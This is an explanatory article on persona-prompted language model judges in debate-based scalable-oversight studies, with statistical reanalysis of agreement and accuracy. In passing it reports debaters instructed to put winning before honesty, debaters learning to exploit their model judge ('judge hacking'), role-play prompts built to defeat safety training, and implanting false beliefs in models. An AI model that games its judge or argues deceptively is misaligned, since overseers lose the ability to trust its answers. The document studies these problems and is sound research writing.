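# Language model judges prompted with personas to simulate people of differing beliefs

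## What is a persona-prompted judge, and why use one?

A persona-prompted judge, or *persona judge*, is a language model instructed to settle a dispute as a particular kind of person would, such as a rural conservative in her fifties who doubts vaccines or a young city-dweller who trusts them. The model reads arguments for and against a claim and gives a verdict. Researchers use persona judges in place of human participants to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A *default judge* is the same kind of model prompted without a persona.

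The supervision problem is called *scalable oversight*. Much AI training depends on people rating a model's answers, and the ratings are only as good as the raters' ability to spot mistakes. When a system can write a convincing answer on a subject its rater doesn't understand, the rater may reward the answer for being convincing even if it is false. Scalable oversight also refers to the methods meant to keep a system truthful even then.

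One of these methods is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know little about the subject, decides which answer is correct. Each debater is rewarded only for winning. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. To test whether the opponent makes a difference, experimenters compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The judge can question the adviser but hears no opposing argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a model of ordinary rating-based training, where the rater also hears from only one system.

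Both protocols depend heavily on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once a debater points it out may end up less biased than before, but if the judge welcomes anything that flatters the bias, the debater who exploits it wins, and training then produces debaters who are good at exploiting it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and backfires with judges below it, but they said nobody knew which side people fall on.

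A judge's *prior belief*, the opinion it holds before hearing any argument, matters a lot for contested claims because people often already have a view on them. More people have an opinion on vaccines, for example, than on an obscure point of chemistry. Without a record of the prior belief, a correct verdict after a debate is also weak evidence that the debate helped, since the judge may already have known the answer.

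### One claim, two judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave the same disputes to human judges and to persona judges modelled on them. The disputes concerned 121 claims about COVID-19, each with a true-or-false label that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than proper surgical ones" at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses.

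Imagine two participants facing that claim. In an earlier survey one of them said that masks give real protection against COVID-19, and the other said that they do not. Rahman and colleagues call people who accept the scientific consensus on the general topic *mainstream* judges and people who doubt it *skeptical* judges. Each participant first marks the claim true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Say the mainstream judge answers "true" at 80 and the skeptic answers "false" at 65. (The numbers are invented; the steps are those of the experiment.)

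Those answers could easily have been reversed. Someone who trusts mask advice might say "true" because the advice ranked surgical masks higher, or "false" because officials had also recommended cloth ones. The skeptic might say "false" because all masks are equally useless, or "true" because cloth masks were always the easiest to dismiss. A general belief influences a specific verdict but doesn't determine it, and in the debate sessions the two groups started out almost equally accurate, at 64.2 percent for mainstream judges and 62.0 percent for skeptics. Carro and colleagues wrote their claims so that a judge's general belief would be more closely tied to the verdict. For example, a judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. They call judges who start from a true general belief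 *grounded* and those who start from a false one *erroneous*.

Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argue opposite sides of the mask question. They give opening arguments in the first round, rebuttals in the second, and closing arguments in the third. After each round, the judge can question either debater or point out a problem. Both debaters quote from a pool of web sources in which the experimenters included factual pages and misinformation, but the judge cannot read the sources themselves. The debaters are told to put winning before absolute honesty. In the consultancy version, the judge would hear from only one of the two debaters, also for three rounds.

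Afterwards the judge marks the claim true or false again, states its new confidence, and writes a few lines of explanation. The experimenters can then compare both verdicts with the label. A change of verdict is a *belief reversal*, which may be a correction or a new mistake.

The published transcripts include a reversal of the second kind. A skeptical participant read a debate on whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The dataset labels this claim "false", and the participant initially agreed, with a confidence of 53. One debater cited a British study in which 43 percent of male donors had antibody-rich plasma, against 29 percent of female donors. The other conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first but argued that women keep theirs for longer. The participant noticed the change of subject, switched to "true" with a confidence of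 78, and wrote that the first debater "wins hands down". The verdict counts as an error, though the reasoning behind it is defensible.

A persona judge is a model that takes the place of a human participant. To create one, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt that begins with one real participant's age, gender, politics, education and similar details, followed by that person's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. One of these is the question about masks, so the prompt based on our first participant includes a "yes" to that question, and the prompt based on our second includes a "no". The default judge's prompt describes it only as an expert judge in a debate. Both kinds of model judge questioned the debaters between rounds, as the human participants did. Under the published prompts, however, a model judge gives a verdict only after the last round, so each session produces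 one verdict, while a human session produces two.

### Why simulate the judge at all

Recruiting people by belief means screening many candidates. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people through the recruitment platform Prolific, shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, and kept 68, half of them mainstream and half skeptical. Skeptics had to believe that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. Of the 68 judges, 51 went on from consultancy to debate.

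Time was a tighter constraint than money. The survey cost $1,973, or about $29 for each judge who qualified, but the study rests on 896 usable sessions of roughly 11 minutes each. That is about 164 hours of human attention to compare two protocols on one topic. Changing the number of rounds, the word limit or the debaters' model means running the sessions again, with people who by then have formed opinions about debates.

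Carro and colleagues avoided that last problem by having each participant judge only one debate, which made each human verdict even more expensive. Model verdicts are far cheaper, and the study collected more than 75,000 of them across over 40 experiments, compared with 507 decisions from human judges.

Training debaters involves almost no human judges. A debater improves by playing many games, and the system can't learn from a game until it has a verdict, so verdicts are needed in large numbers and at any hour. Several groups have therefore trained debaters against model judges. In one such project, which Carro and colleagues discuss, accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, a failure known as *judge hacking*.

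The argument for using a persona is that a default judge, though just as cheap and available, may not share the convictions of the public whose judgment the experiment is about. Even if debate helps a neutral model find the truth about masks, it may not help someone who has distrusted mask advice since 2020.

### Where the idea came from

Persona judges draw on two lines of work. The first is a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, which called on social scientists to join AI safety research. They argued that whether debate works depends partly on facts about human psychology that can only be learned through experiments on people. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, and what happens when a question touches on a known bias. Language models of the time could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed that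 people play the debaters as well. Persona judges reverse that substitution by using a model in place of the human judge, because model debaters are now easy to come by but human judges are scarce.

The second line of research comes from political science. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) proposed using language models as samples of human respondents. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories from the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American surveys, then had GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, continue each text as that person. They called the method *silicon sampling*. In one test, the simulated respondents listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, as human respondents had done. Readers who did not know the source judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists to be written by humans.

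A persona judge has to do more than that success demonstrated. Argyle and colleagues claimed that the model could reproduce the spread of answers within a group, but said explicitly that this does not mean it can simulate a specific individual. A persona judge built from one participant's survey answers, and then checked against that same participant's verdicts, has to simulate a specific individual. Its task also differs from that of a survey respondent, who reports an opinion. The judge has to read several hundred words of argument from people trying to change that opinion, and then decide whether they have succeeded.

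### A faithful copy or a better judge

Researchers use persona judges for two different purposes, often in the same paper. Rahman and colleagues, for example, set out to analyze both how closely their model judges simulate people with different beliefs and whether the models outperform those people.

The first aim requires *fidelity*, meaning that the simulated judge should reproduce the person's verdicts, mistakes and changes of mind. The usual measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the simulated and real judges give the same verdict. The second aim requires *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that match the established truth.

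A judge that is more accurate than the person it simulates cannot be a perfect copy of that person. If a person rules on 100 true-or-false claims and gets 70 right, a perfect copy also gets 70 right and agrees with the person on all 100. A flawless judge gets all 100 right, so it agrees with the person on only the 70 they got right. In general, the agreement rate can be no higher than 100 percent minus the difference between the two accuracies. Rahman and colleagues' main result is that persona judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy in debates where people reached 70.1 percent. That higher accuracy is useful if the aim is to judge correctly, but it limits how faithfully the judges can simulate those people.

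A simulated judge can also match a person's accuracy without simulating that person faithfully. If both judge 70 of 100 claims correctly but make their 30 errors on different claims, they agree on only 40. The simulated judge may therefore have different weaknesses from the person, and a debater who learned to exploit those weaknesses would have learned little about exploiting people.

Which standard applies depends on how the judge will be used. If a laboratory wants to know whether debate would help people who distrust mask advice, it needs a judge that distrusts the advice as stubbornly as they do and falls for the same tricks. A judge wiser than those people would make debate look safer than it is. If the laboratory instead needs a judge whose verdicts will train the next model, a faithful copy of those people would be a liability, because it would reward arguments that appeal to human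 prejudice.

Questions of value are harder to classify because they have no label to score answers against. For these questions, Irving and Askell wanted the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and every bias pointed out. This differs from both the person's actual verdict and an answer that someone else has certified as correct.

The prompts themselves show the same confusion. The persona prompt that Rahman and colleagues used gives the model a set of beliefs, then tells it to keep an analytical and objective tone and to examine the evidence rigorously. Real participants did not always behave like that. One skeptic answered an adviser's closing argument with "that is good to hear, i think the spread of covid was over rated", whereas a persona judge with skeptical beliefs, hearing about an early vaccine trial, asked its adviser for comparative data or benchmarks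 from other vaccines. Carro and colleagues found a similar tension in their own prompt, which tells the model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and also to revise that perspective if the debate gives strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how a model balances the two instructions rather than real revision of belief.

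## How is a model made to judge as someone else would?

An experimenter can make a model judge as someone else would by changing the text it reads or the numbers it computes as it reads. Most persona judges rely only on text, which experimenters put in the *system prompt*, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation and applies to all of it. Rahman and colleagues used a single long system prompt. Carro and colleagues compared several methods, from stating a belief in one sentence to directly changing the model's internal activity.

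### Stating a belief

The simplest method is to tell the model what it believes. Carro and colleagues' system prompt names a topic and gives a general belief about it, for example that humans have never built an aircraft that reliably reaches the speed of sound. It then instructs the model to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" and never to refuse an answer. The resulting judge is grounded if the belief is true and erroneous if it is false.

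Model judges need an assigned belief because they can already answer most of the questions correctly. Without one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement about 85 percent of the time before any debate, which left few errors for a debate to correct.

To check whether the judge answers according to its assigned belief, the experimenters ask it before the debate which of two specific statements is correct. The system prompt mentions neither statement. For example, a judge told that nobody has yet built an exascale computer must choose whether a machine called Frontier was the first public exascale computer or the first public petascale computer, a class a thousand times slower. Choosing petascale matches the assigned belief. Carro and colleagues call the share of matching answers *alignment*. When the belief was stated, alignment ranged from about 85 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2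 to about 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Describing a person

Rahman and colleagues' prompt gives detailed demographics, including the kind of place where the participant grew up, household income, ethnicity, first language and religion. It also includes 13 yes-or-no answers about COVID-19, on topics ranging from the origin of the virus to whether blood type affects susceptibility. Because the answers don't record degrees of belief, a participant who half suspects that the virus was man-made and one who is certain of it get the same line in the prompt.

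Some of those lines nearly settle the dispute. The experimenters had GPT-4o match participants with claims that resembled their survey questions. For example, one claim is that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently improves the outlook of hospitalised patients, and one survey question asks whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment. A judge whose persona includes a "yes" to that question has very little to infer. The claim about cloth and surgical masks is much less similar to the question of whether masks work.

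The two teams also differ in what they ask the model to do with its beliefs. Carro and colleagues tell the judge to rely only on its prior belief and the arguments, and to set its general knowledge aside. Rahman and colleagues never tell the judge to use its beliefs, so a model could ignore all 13 answers and still follow every instruction. Their judges gave no verdict before the arguments, so there is no alignment figure to show whether they adopted the beliefs.

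Their persona prompt also differs from the default prompt in ways unrelated to personas. It tells the judge to treat evidence as verified only if a source link accompanies it, and to note significant claims that lack proper evidence. The default prompt has the judge assess more loosely how well the debaters use their sources. These stricter rules may explain some of the persona judges' advantage in accuracy over default judges.

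Carro and colleagues built their demographic profiles from a list of personas, not from real participants. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) had used the list to test whether a persona changes how well a model reasons. Carro and colleagues kept 17 of its 19 entries, such as "a lifelong Republican" and "a physically-disabled person", and dropped the supporters of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. For each profile, they drew one entry at random from each of five groups: disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation. One judge might be an able-bodied Hispanic woman who is an atheist and a lifelong Republican. There are 320 possible combinations. If every entry is equally likely, half the judges are physically disabled and three in five are transgender or non-binary. The judges are varied, but they don't resemble any public whose judgment an experimenter might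 want to predict.

Gupta and colleagues gave models 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. A June 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 33 percent lower, in relative terms, when answering as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In 58 percent of the disabled persona's errors, the model declined to answer, citing limits it presumed the persona had. The rest were ordinary mistakes. Those models are long out of date, and one of the instructions explicitly asked the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". Even so, the results are a clear warning that a demographic label can make a persona judge reason worse without giving it a different opinion. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge's reasoning or its opinion has changed. Forbidding refusals, as Carro and colleagues do, still leaves the ordinary mistakes, which are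 harder to spot.

### Changing the activations

A prompted model has to infer what a skeptic would think. *Persona capping* pushes the model's internal state towards that of a chosen character. It requires access to the model's internals, so Carro and colleagues used it only on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B).

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is an *activation*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in this space that tracks how far a model is acting as its usual helpful assistant rather than as some other character. The paper introduced *activation capping* to keep models near the assistant end. In two larger models, capping reduced harmful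 responses by nearly 60 percent on role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, with no loss of performance on the paper's tests. Carro and colleagues instead used the method to hold a model in a different character.

The experimenters first chose 20 characters, ten whom they expected to hold true beliefs about science and ten whom they expected to hold false ones. They wrote three descriptions of each character. One description of the "aviophobe" is of a skeptic with little scientific training and a lifelong fear of flying, who tends to dismiss bold scientific announcements as overhyped. The model answered 50 open-ended questions on scientific themes under each description, for a total of 150 responses per character. At every layer, the experimenters averaged the activations for a character's responses and subtracted the average for responses the model gave as its default self.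 The difference, scaled to length one, is the persona's axis at that layer, written **v**.

While the model judges, the following rule adjusts its activation **h** at each chosen layer:

**h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)**

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is a number that measures how far the activation extends along the persona's axis, and τ (tau) is a threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If the activation extends to 7, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If it extends only to 3, the difference is −2. Subtracting −2 times **v** adds 2 times **v**, which brings the activation up to 5. The "cap" therefore sets a minimum, not a maximum, on how much the model resembles the persona.

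Carro and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the persona's own values, which keeps the model at or above the lower end of the persona's normal range. Lu and colleagues also used the 25th percentile, but took it from a pool that mixed default responses with role-play, so the same percentile sets a different standard in the two papers.

The rule applied to eight consecutive layers. Lu and colleagues had searched for the best layers in each model they capped, but Carro and colleagues report a search only for Qwen. Such settings may not carry over well. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages.

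A bigger worry is that the axis captures only the average difference between a type of person and the default assistant, not any belief about supersonic aircraft. Religion appears in the labels of six of the ten characters chosen to be wrong and none of the ten chosen to be right, though one of the latter is a "biologist atheist". An axis built from such characters may reflect piety, caution or gloom as well as doubts about science. It also depends on the experimenters' guess about which sorts of people are mistaken.

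### Which methods work

Carro and colleagues measured alignment in the three open models by checking which of the two statements each model rated more probable. A method with no effect would score 50 percent on average, however much the model knew. For example, if a model picks the true statement 70 percent of the time regardless of its instructions, its grounded version scores 70 percent and its erroneous version scores 30 percent, for an average of 50 percent.

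| Method | All judges (%) | Erroneous Llama (%) | Erroneous Qwen (%) | Erroneous Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping alone | 58.0 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 76.9 |
| Stated belief and capping | 75.6 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 92.8 |
| Stated belief | 76.3 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 88.7 |
| Stated belief and demographics | 77.9 | 74.8 | 63.6 | 86.7 |
| All three | 79.0 | 76.5 | 69.3 | 100.0 |

Capping alone did little in two of the models. Llama picked the true statement 71.2 percent of the time when capped towards the well-informed characters and 65.7 percent when capped towards the others. Some of the apparent false belief in Gemma, where capping seems to have worked, is probably just damage from the capping. Gemma's accuracy also fell when it was capped towards the well-informed characters, from 72.3 percent with no intervention to 61.5 percent.

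Every method that includes a stated belief did significantly better than capping alone, and those methods did not differ significantly from one another. Adding a demographic profile to the belief raised the average by 1.6 points but made no difference in Llama. This isn't surprising, since race, religion and party are weak predictors of whether someone has heard of exascale computers. They might matter more for vaccines, where American opinion follows party lines. But Carro and colleagues didn't test a profile without a belief in these models, and Rahman and colleagues didn't separate the two either. The evidence so far suggests that an experimenter who knows what a person believes should state it and not expect much from the rest of the profile.

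### Believers who are too consistent

Carro and colleagues ran the same check on their human judges, whose general beliefs were their own. The humans' general beliefs matched their specific answers in 67 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for model judges with a stated belief across all the experiments. The models also reported higher confidence. Before the debates, the Claude Sonnet 4 judges who were wrong reported an average confidence of 83 out of 100, compared with 61 for the humans who were wrong.

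People don't always apply their beliefs consistently. Someone can doubt that civilians can travel to space and still remember reading about the all-civilian Inspiration4 flight of 2021. A model prompted with the same doubt tends to apply it to every statement. Gemma chose the false statement every time under all three methods.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that few people know about, and they recorded a general belief by asking participants to pick one of two statements. Some participants must have been guessing, and a guess about the topic poorly predicts a guess about a detail. The gap might be narrower for people with firm convictions. Still, the model judges stood in for the participants in this study, and as copies of them, the erroneous judges begin with too few correct opinions for a debater to build on.

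### Persuasion or obedience

Carro and colleagues allow the judge to revise its assigned belief for "sufficiently strong reasons", which makes a changed verdict hard to interpret because different causes can produce the same verdict. If a judge assigned a false belief switches to the true statement after a debate, the arguments may have persuaded it. It may also have treated any competent argument as sufficient reason to revise, or dropped the role and answered from what the model learned in training.

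Grounded judges allow a cleaner test, because their assigned belief and the model's own knowledge both favour the true statement. When a grounded judge switches to the false statement, the arguments must have caused the switch. Claude Sonnet 4's grounded judges switched in 20.5 percent of consultancy sessions, which is too often to dismiss. The strong form of the objection, that changed verdicts reflect only the instructions, therefore fails.

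The prompt doesn't define "sufficiently strong", so each model applies its own threshold, and a different wording could raise or lower it. With the same wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro's erroneous judges became more accurate after debate and GPT-5.2's became less accurate. One could measure the wording's effect by deleting the judge's permission to change its mind, or by replacing the debate with irrelevant text, and counting how many verdicts still change. Carro and colleagues list neither condition. How often a persona judge changes its mind depends partly on how the experimenter phrased the request, so without these controls it is weak evidence of how often a person would.

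Comparisons between protocols should be safer if the prompts are worded the same way, but the published prompts differ slightly. The debate prompt repeats the judge's earlier answer just before the verdict, unlike the consultancy prompt. When given a stated belief, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict in 14 percent of debates and 25 percent of consultancy sessions. The reminder may explain part of that difference.

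### Does the model believe it?

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what a belief is in a language model or how to test for one, which is partly why they tried several methods.

Beliefs stated in the system prompt carry over to statements that the prompt never mentions. They therefore do fairly well as beliefs if a belief is whatever reliably shapes a system's answers, which is an arguable definition. But the experimenters wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, so a model could reason from that belief to the statement without holding either. An astronomer asked to suppose that nobody has ever confirmed a planet outside the solar system will correctly conclude, without believing it, that the James Webb telescope hasn't confirmed one either.

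A model judging in an assigned role still seems to be influenced by what it knows, though less than by the role. In experiments with panels of several judges, Carro and colleagues separated the effects of role and truth on the judges' stated confidence. Confidence was 10 points higher when a verdict matched the assigned belief and 3.5 points higher when it was correct, whatever the assigned belief.

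Researchers can also change the model itself instead of only prompting it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how firmly models hold false facts that researchers implant in them. Its methods include prompting, editing the model, and training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all repeat the false fact. Even its prompting method uses 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues retrained their judges, so every persona judge described here keeps its original knowledge and is only prompted to play a role.

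Asking a model to judge may itself weaken its persona. Lu and colleagues mapped hundreds of characters and found that those most like the default assistant included the evaluator, the reviewer and the analyst. They also found that requests for technical explanations and other bounded tasks kept models in their default character. They did not study debate judges, but a model judging as a skeptic must also act as an evaluator, and an instruction to weigh the evidence step by step may draw it back towards the default assistant.

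## Do persona judges reach the same verdicts as the people they imitate?

Rahman and colleagues reran the disputes their human participants had judged, using a persona judge built from each participant. After debates, the persona judge gave the same verdict as its participant 66.1 percent of the time. A default judge, whose prompt contained nothing about the participant, matched the participant's verdict 67.9 percent of the time. Much of the persona judge's agreement has nothing to do with imitation, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree.

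### How the people judged

The participants completed 448 usable consultancy sessions and 448 usable debates. After debate, 70.1 percent of human verdicts were correct. Accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptics. These differences don't show how much either protocol improved on a person's first guess.

Other published figures allow a rough estimate of each group's accuracy after consultancy. After debate, the odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for skeptics. Given the overall accuracy of 70.1 percent, this puts mainstream judges at about 71 percent and skeptics at about 69 percent. Subtracting 15.2 and 4.7 points, respectively, gives about 56 and 64 percent after consultancy.

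| Accuracy of human verdicts (%) | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| After debate (estimated) | 71 | 69 |
| After consultancy (estimated) | 56 | 64 |

The estimates do not include the adjustments that Rahman and colleagues made for participants' other traits, but they imply an odds ratio of about 0.7 for consultancy, which agrees with the published ratio of 0.70.

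On these numbers, debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The difference between 15.2 and 4.7 comes almost entirely from consultancy. If people were about as accurate before consultancy as before debate, a lone adviser lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by roughly eight points and barely changed the skeptics'. Mainstream judges may more readily trust an adviser who cites studies, even one arguing for the wrong answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

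The contrast may also be luck. To check whether debate helps one group more than the other, Rahman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct verdict:

**logit(p) = β₀ + β₁·Belief + β₂·Protocol + β₃·(Belief × Protocol) + β₄·LLM experience + u**

Here p is the probability that a participant judges a claim correctly, and u allows for some participants being better judges than others. The term β₃ measures how much the benefit of debate depends on the judge's beliefs. As an odds ratio, it was 1.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74). A ratio of 1 would mean no dependence, and the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with debate helping both groups equally.

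The confidence results favour debate more clearly. A *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always reports 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. Participants started slightly worse than that, at 0.272 before debate and 0.266 before consultancy. Debate improved their score to 0.231. Consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, worsened it to 0.335, so they would have scored better by reporting 50 percent confidence in every claim.

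Some of debate's lead over consultancy may come from having better and more practised judges. Every participant did consultancy first, and the experimenters picked the 51 debate judges partly for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. This selection also affects the comparison with persona judges, because the human score of 70.1 percent comes from that group. A less careful group might have scored lower, which would widen the lead of any model that beat the selected group.

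The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy is 4 to 10 percent across the two topics. The advantage for COVID-19 is about 10 points in the estimates above, so the advantage for climate is presumably 4. An earlier version used climate claims only with model judges. It drew 184 claims from an existing fact-checking dataset and counted 146 as true and 37 as false, which leaves one unaccounted for. A judge who always answered "true" would score about 80 percent on that set, so high accuracy there would mean little. The comparison between persona judges and the people they imitate covers only COVID-19, as do the beliefs in the personas.

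### How often the copies matched

Rahman and colleagues reran both protocols with and without each participant's persona.

| Agreement with the human judge (%) | All | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, default judge | 52.2 | 53.7 | 50.7 |
| Consultancy, persona judge | 64.7 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Debate, default judge | 67.9 | 65.5 | 70.4 |
| Debate, persona judge | 66.1 | 67.2 | 64.8 |

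Personas helped only in consultancy. Based on the percentages, the persona judge matched the person it imitated in 290 of 448 consultancy sessions, compared with 234 for the default judge. In debate, the persona judge matched in 296 sessions, compared with 304 for the default judge.

The small loss in debate came from the skeptics. With a persona, the model matched the skeptic's verdict in 140 of 216 cases, compared with 152 for the default judge. The difference of 12 could be chance, and the persona gained four matches among mainstream judges. But an experimenter would most want personas for skeptics, since a default judge presumably already shares most of the mainstream judges' views. On this evidence, giving the model 13 survey answers and a demographic profile did not help it predict what a skeptic would decide after a debate.

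A judge's questions shape what the debaters argue next, so by the closing arguments of the reruns, each model had read a different debate from the corresponding participant. This probably lowered agreement somewhat, but it would have done so for default judges too, so it doesn't explain why the personas failed to help.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate "captures diverse human judgment patterns inherently", whereas consultancy needs personas to do so. But the high agreement in debate may simply be because debate led both the people and the models to mostly correct verdicts.

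### Agreement that comes from being right

The published significance tests compare each agreement rate with 50 percent, which is what two people tossing coins would achieve. That is too easy a standard for judges who are right most of the time. Suppose one judge is right with probability p and another with probability q, and that nothing connects their mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

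**expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)**

Persona judges agreed with the people they imitated in 66.1 percent of cases, less than five points above the roughly 61.5 percent expected if their verdicts were independent. People were right after 70.1 percent of debates and persona judges after 78.5 percent, so independent verdicts would both be right in 55.0 percent of cases (0.701 × 0.785) and both wrong in 6.4 percent (0.299 × 0.215).

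A chance-corrected score puts this on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce and 1 means perfect agreement:

**κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

For the persona judges, κ (kappa) is (0.661 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615), or about 0.12. Default judges were right 69.8 percent of the time, so their expected agreement with people is only 58.0 percent, and their observed agreement of 67.9 percent gives a κ of about 0.24. Rahman and colleagues don't make this correction; the scores follow from their published percentages. Cohen's kappa, the usual version of the statistic, instead sets chance agreement by how often each judge answers "true". If everyone answers "true" half the time, it gives the persona judges about 0.32, which includes the agreement from both judges finding the truth that the stricter version leaves out.

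By the same percentages, people reach the wrong verdict in about 30 of every 100 debates. The persona judge repeats about 9 of those errors and gets the other 21 debates right. It also makes about 13 mistakes in debates that the person judged correctly. The default judge repeats about 14 of the 30 errors and makes about 16 of its own. An experimenter looking for debates that mislead people would therefore find fewer than a third of them with the persona judge and nearly half with the default judge.

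These calculations rest on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the headline accuracies also hold in the reruns used to measure agreement. They may not, because the model judges' accuracies seem to come from a different set of sessions. All four published debate figures (78.5, 77.3, 69.8 and 70.7 percent) correspond to whole numbers of verdicts out of 242, twice the number of claims, and none corresponds to a whole number out of 448. The models probably judged every claim twice in a separate run. The persona judges could have been less accurate in the reruns, which would raise their κ. If they were right only 70 percent of the time, κ would be 0.19, still a little below the default judge's score.

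The other assumption, that all claims are equally hard, is surely false, and this matters more. Suppose half the claims are easy, with people getting 90 percent right and persona judges 95 percent, and half are hard, with scores of 50 and 62 percent. The averages would be 70 and 78.5 percent, almost exactly the published figures. If the persona judges' mistakes were unrelated to people's within each half, the two would agree on 86 percent of the easy claims and 50 percent of the hard ones. The average, 68 percent, is higher than the agreement the persona judges actually achieved. This split is invented but not extreme, so differences in difficulty could account for all of the apparent resemblance. They would also shrink the default judge's κ.

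Existing data could probably settle whether persona judges simulate particular participants. The 448 debates covered 121 claims, so each claim had between three and four human judges on average. If a persona judge simulates a participant, it should agree with that participant more often than with the other people who judged the same claim. If it agrees equally with all of them, the persona has captured nothing specific to the individual.

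### How often do two people agree?

An agreement rate of 66 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree with each other, and the published rates all compare a person with a model. By the formula above, two people who are each right 70.1 percent of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on 58 percent of debates. The true rate between people is probably higher, because some claims are easier to judge than others and some arguments mislead nearly everyone.

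A persona judge that matches a skeptic 64.8 percent of the time could be a good or a poor substitute, depending on how often two skeptics agree with each other. If two skeptics who watch debates on the same claim agree 62 percent of the time, the persona judge is as good a stand-in as another skeptic, and a laboratory that couldn't recruit skeptics might reasonably settle for it. If two skeptics agree 80 percent of the time, the persona judge is a poor substitute for either of them.

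No simulation can be expected to match a person's verdicts more reliably than that person would repeat them. Someone who marks a claim "true" with a confidence of 53, as one skeptic did with the claim about antibodies in men and women, might well have marked it "false" on another day. Having some participants judge the same debate twice would show how consistent people are, though they might remember their earlier answers.

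### Why personas helped in consultancy

Consultancy offers the best evidence that the personas had an effect. By the estimates above, people were right in about 60 percent of consultancy sessions. If a model judge was right 50 to 80 percent of the time and its verdicts were unrelated to theirs, it would be expected to agree with them in 50 to 56 percent of sessions. The default judge's 52.2 percent agreement falls within that range, while the persona judge's 64.7 percent is clearly above it.

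That extra agreement could come from a shared belief, but it could also come from a shared tendency to accept the adviser's answer. Both judges in a consultancy comparison hear an adviser defend the same answer, so two judges inclined to accept it will often give the same verdict whatever they believe about COVID-19. If each independently accepts the answer four times in five, they agree 68 percent of the time. The persona prompt's stricter rules about what counts as verified evidence could have changed how readily the model accepted an adviser's word, and happened to bring its acceptance rate closer to the human one.

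The gains were similar for mainstream judges (13.7 points) and skeptics (11.3), which fits this account fairly well, since a change in the model's general attitude to advisers would affect both groups about equally. But the account holds only if people followed the adviser often and the default judge followed it much less. Rahman and colleagues found that a default GPT-4o judge lost a lot of accuracy when its adviser was wrong, which suggests that it didn't resist advice. The belief explanation remains possible, but counting how often each kind of judge accepted the adviser's answer would help decide between the two.

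Debate leaves less room for either effect. The judge hears a case for each answer, so there is no single adviser to agree with, and there is always an argument against the judge's prior belief. People and models may both rely less on their starting opinions after hearing both sides. If so, a persona would affect the verdict less, even if the model plays it well.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

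The persona judges were unimpressive at matching the verdicts of the people they imitated, but they were more accurate than the other judges in the experiment, human or model. They reached 78.5 percent accuracy in debates, compared with 70.1 percent for people, 69.8 percent for the default GPT-4o judge and 70.7 percent for a default judge using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. The debaters knew the judge's persona in that condition, but persona judges still scored 77.3 percent when the debaters did not.

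Rahman and colleagues take these results as a sign that persona judges could help supervise the most advanced AI systems. A supervisor needs a judge that picks the true answer more often, so the persona judges' eight extra points of accuracy are useful even though they make the judges less like the average person.

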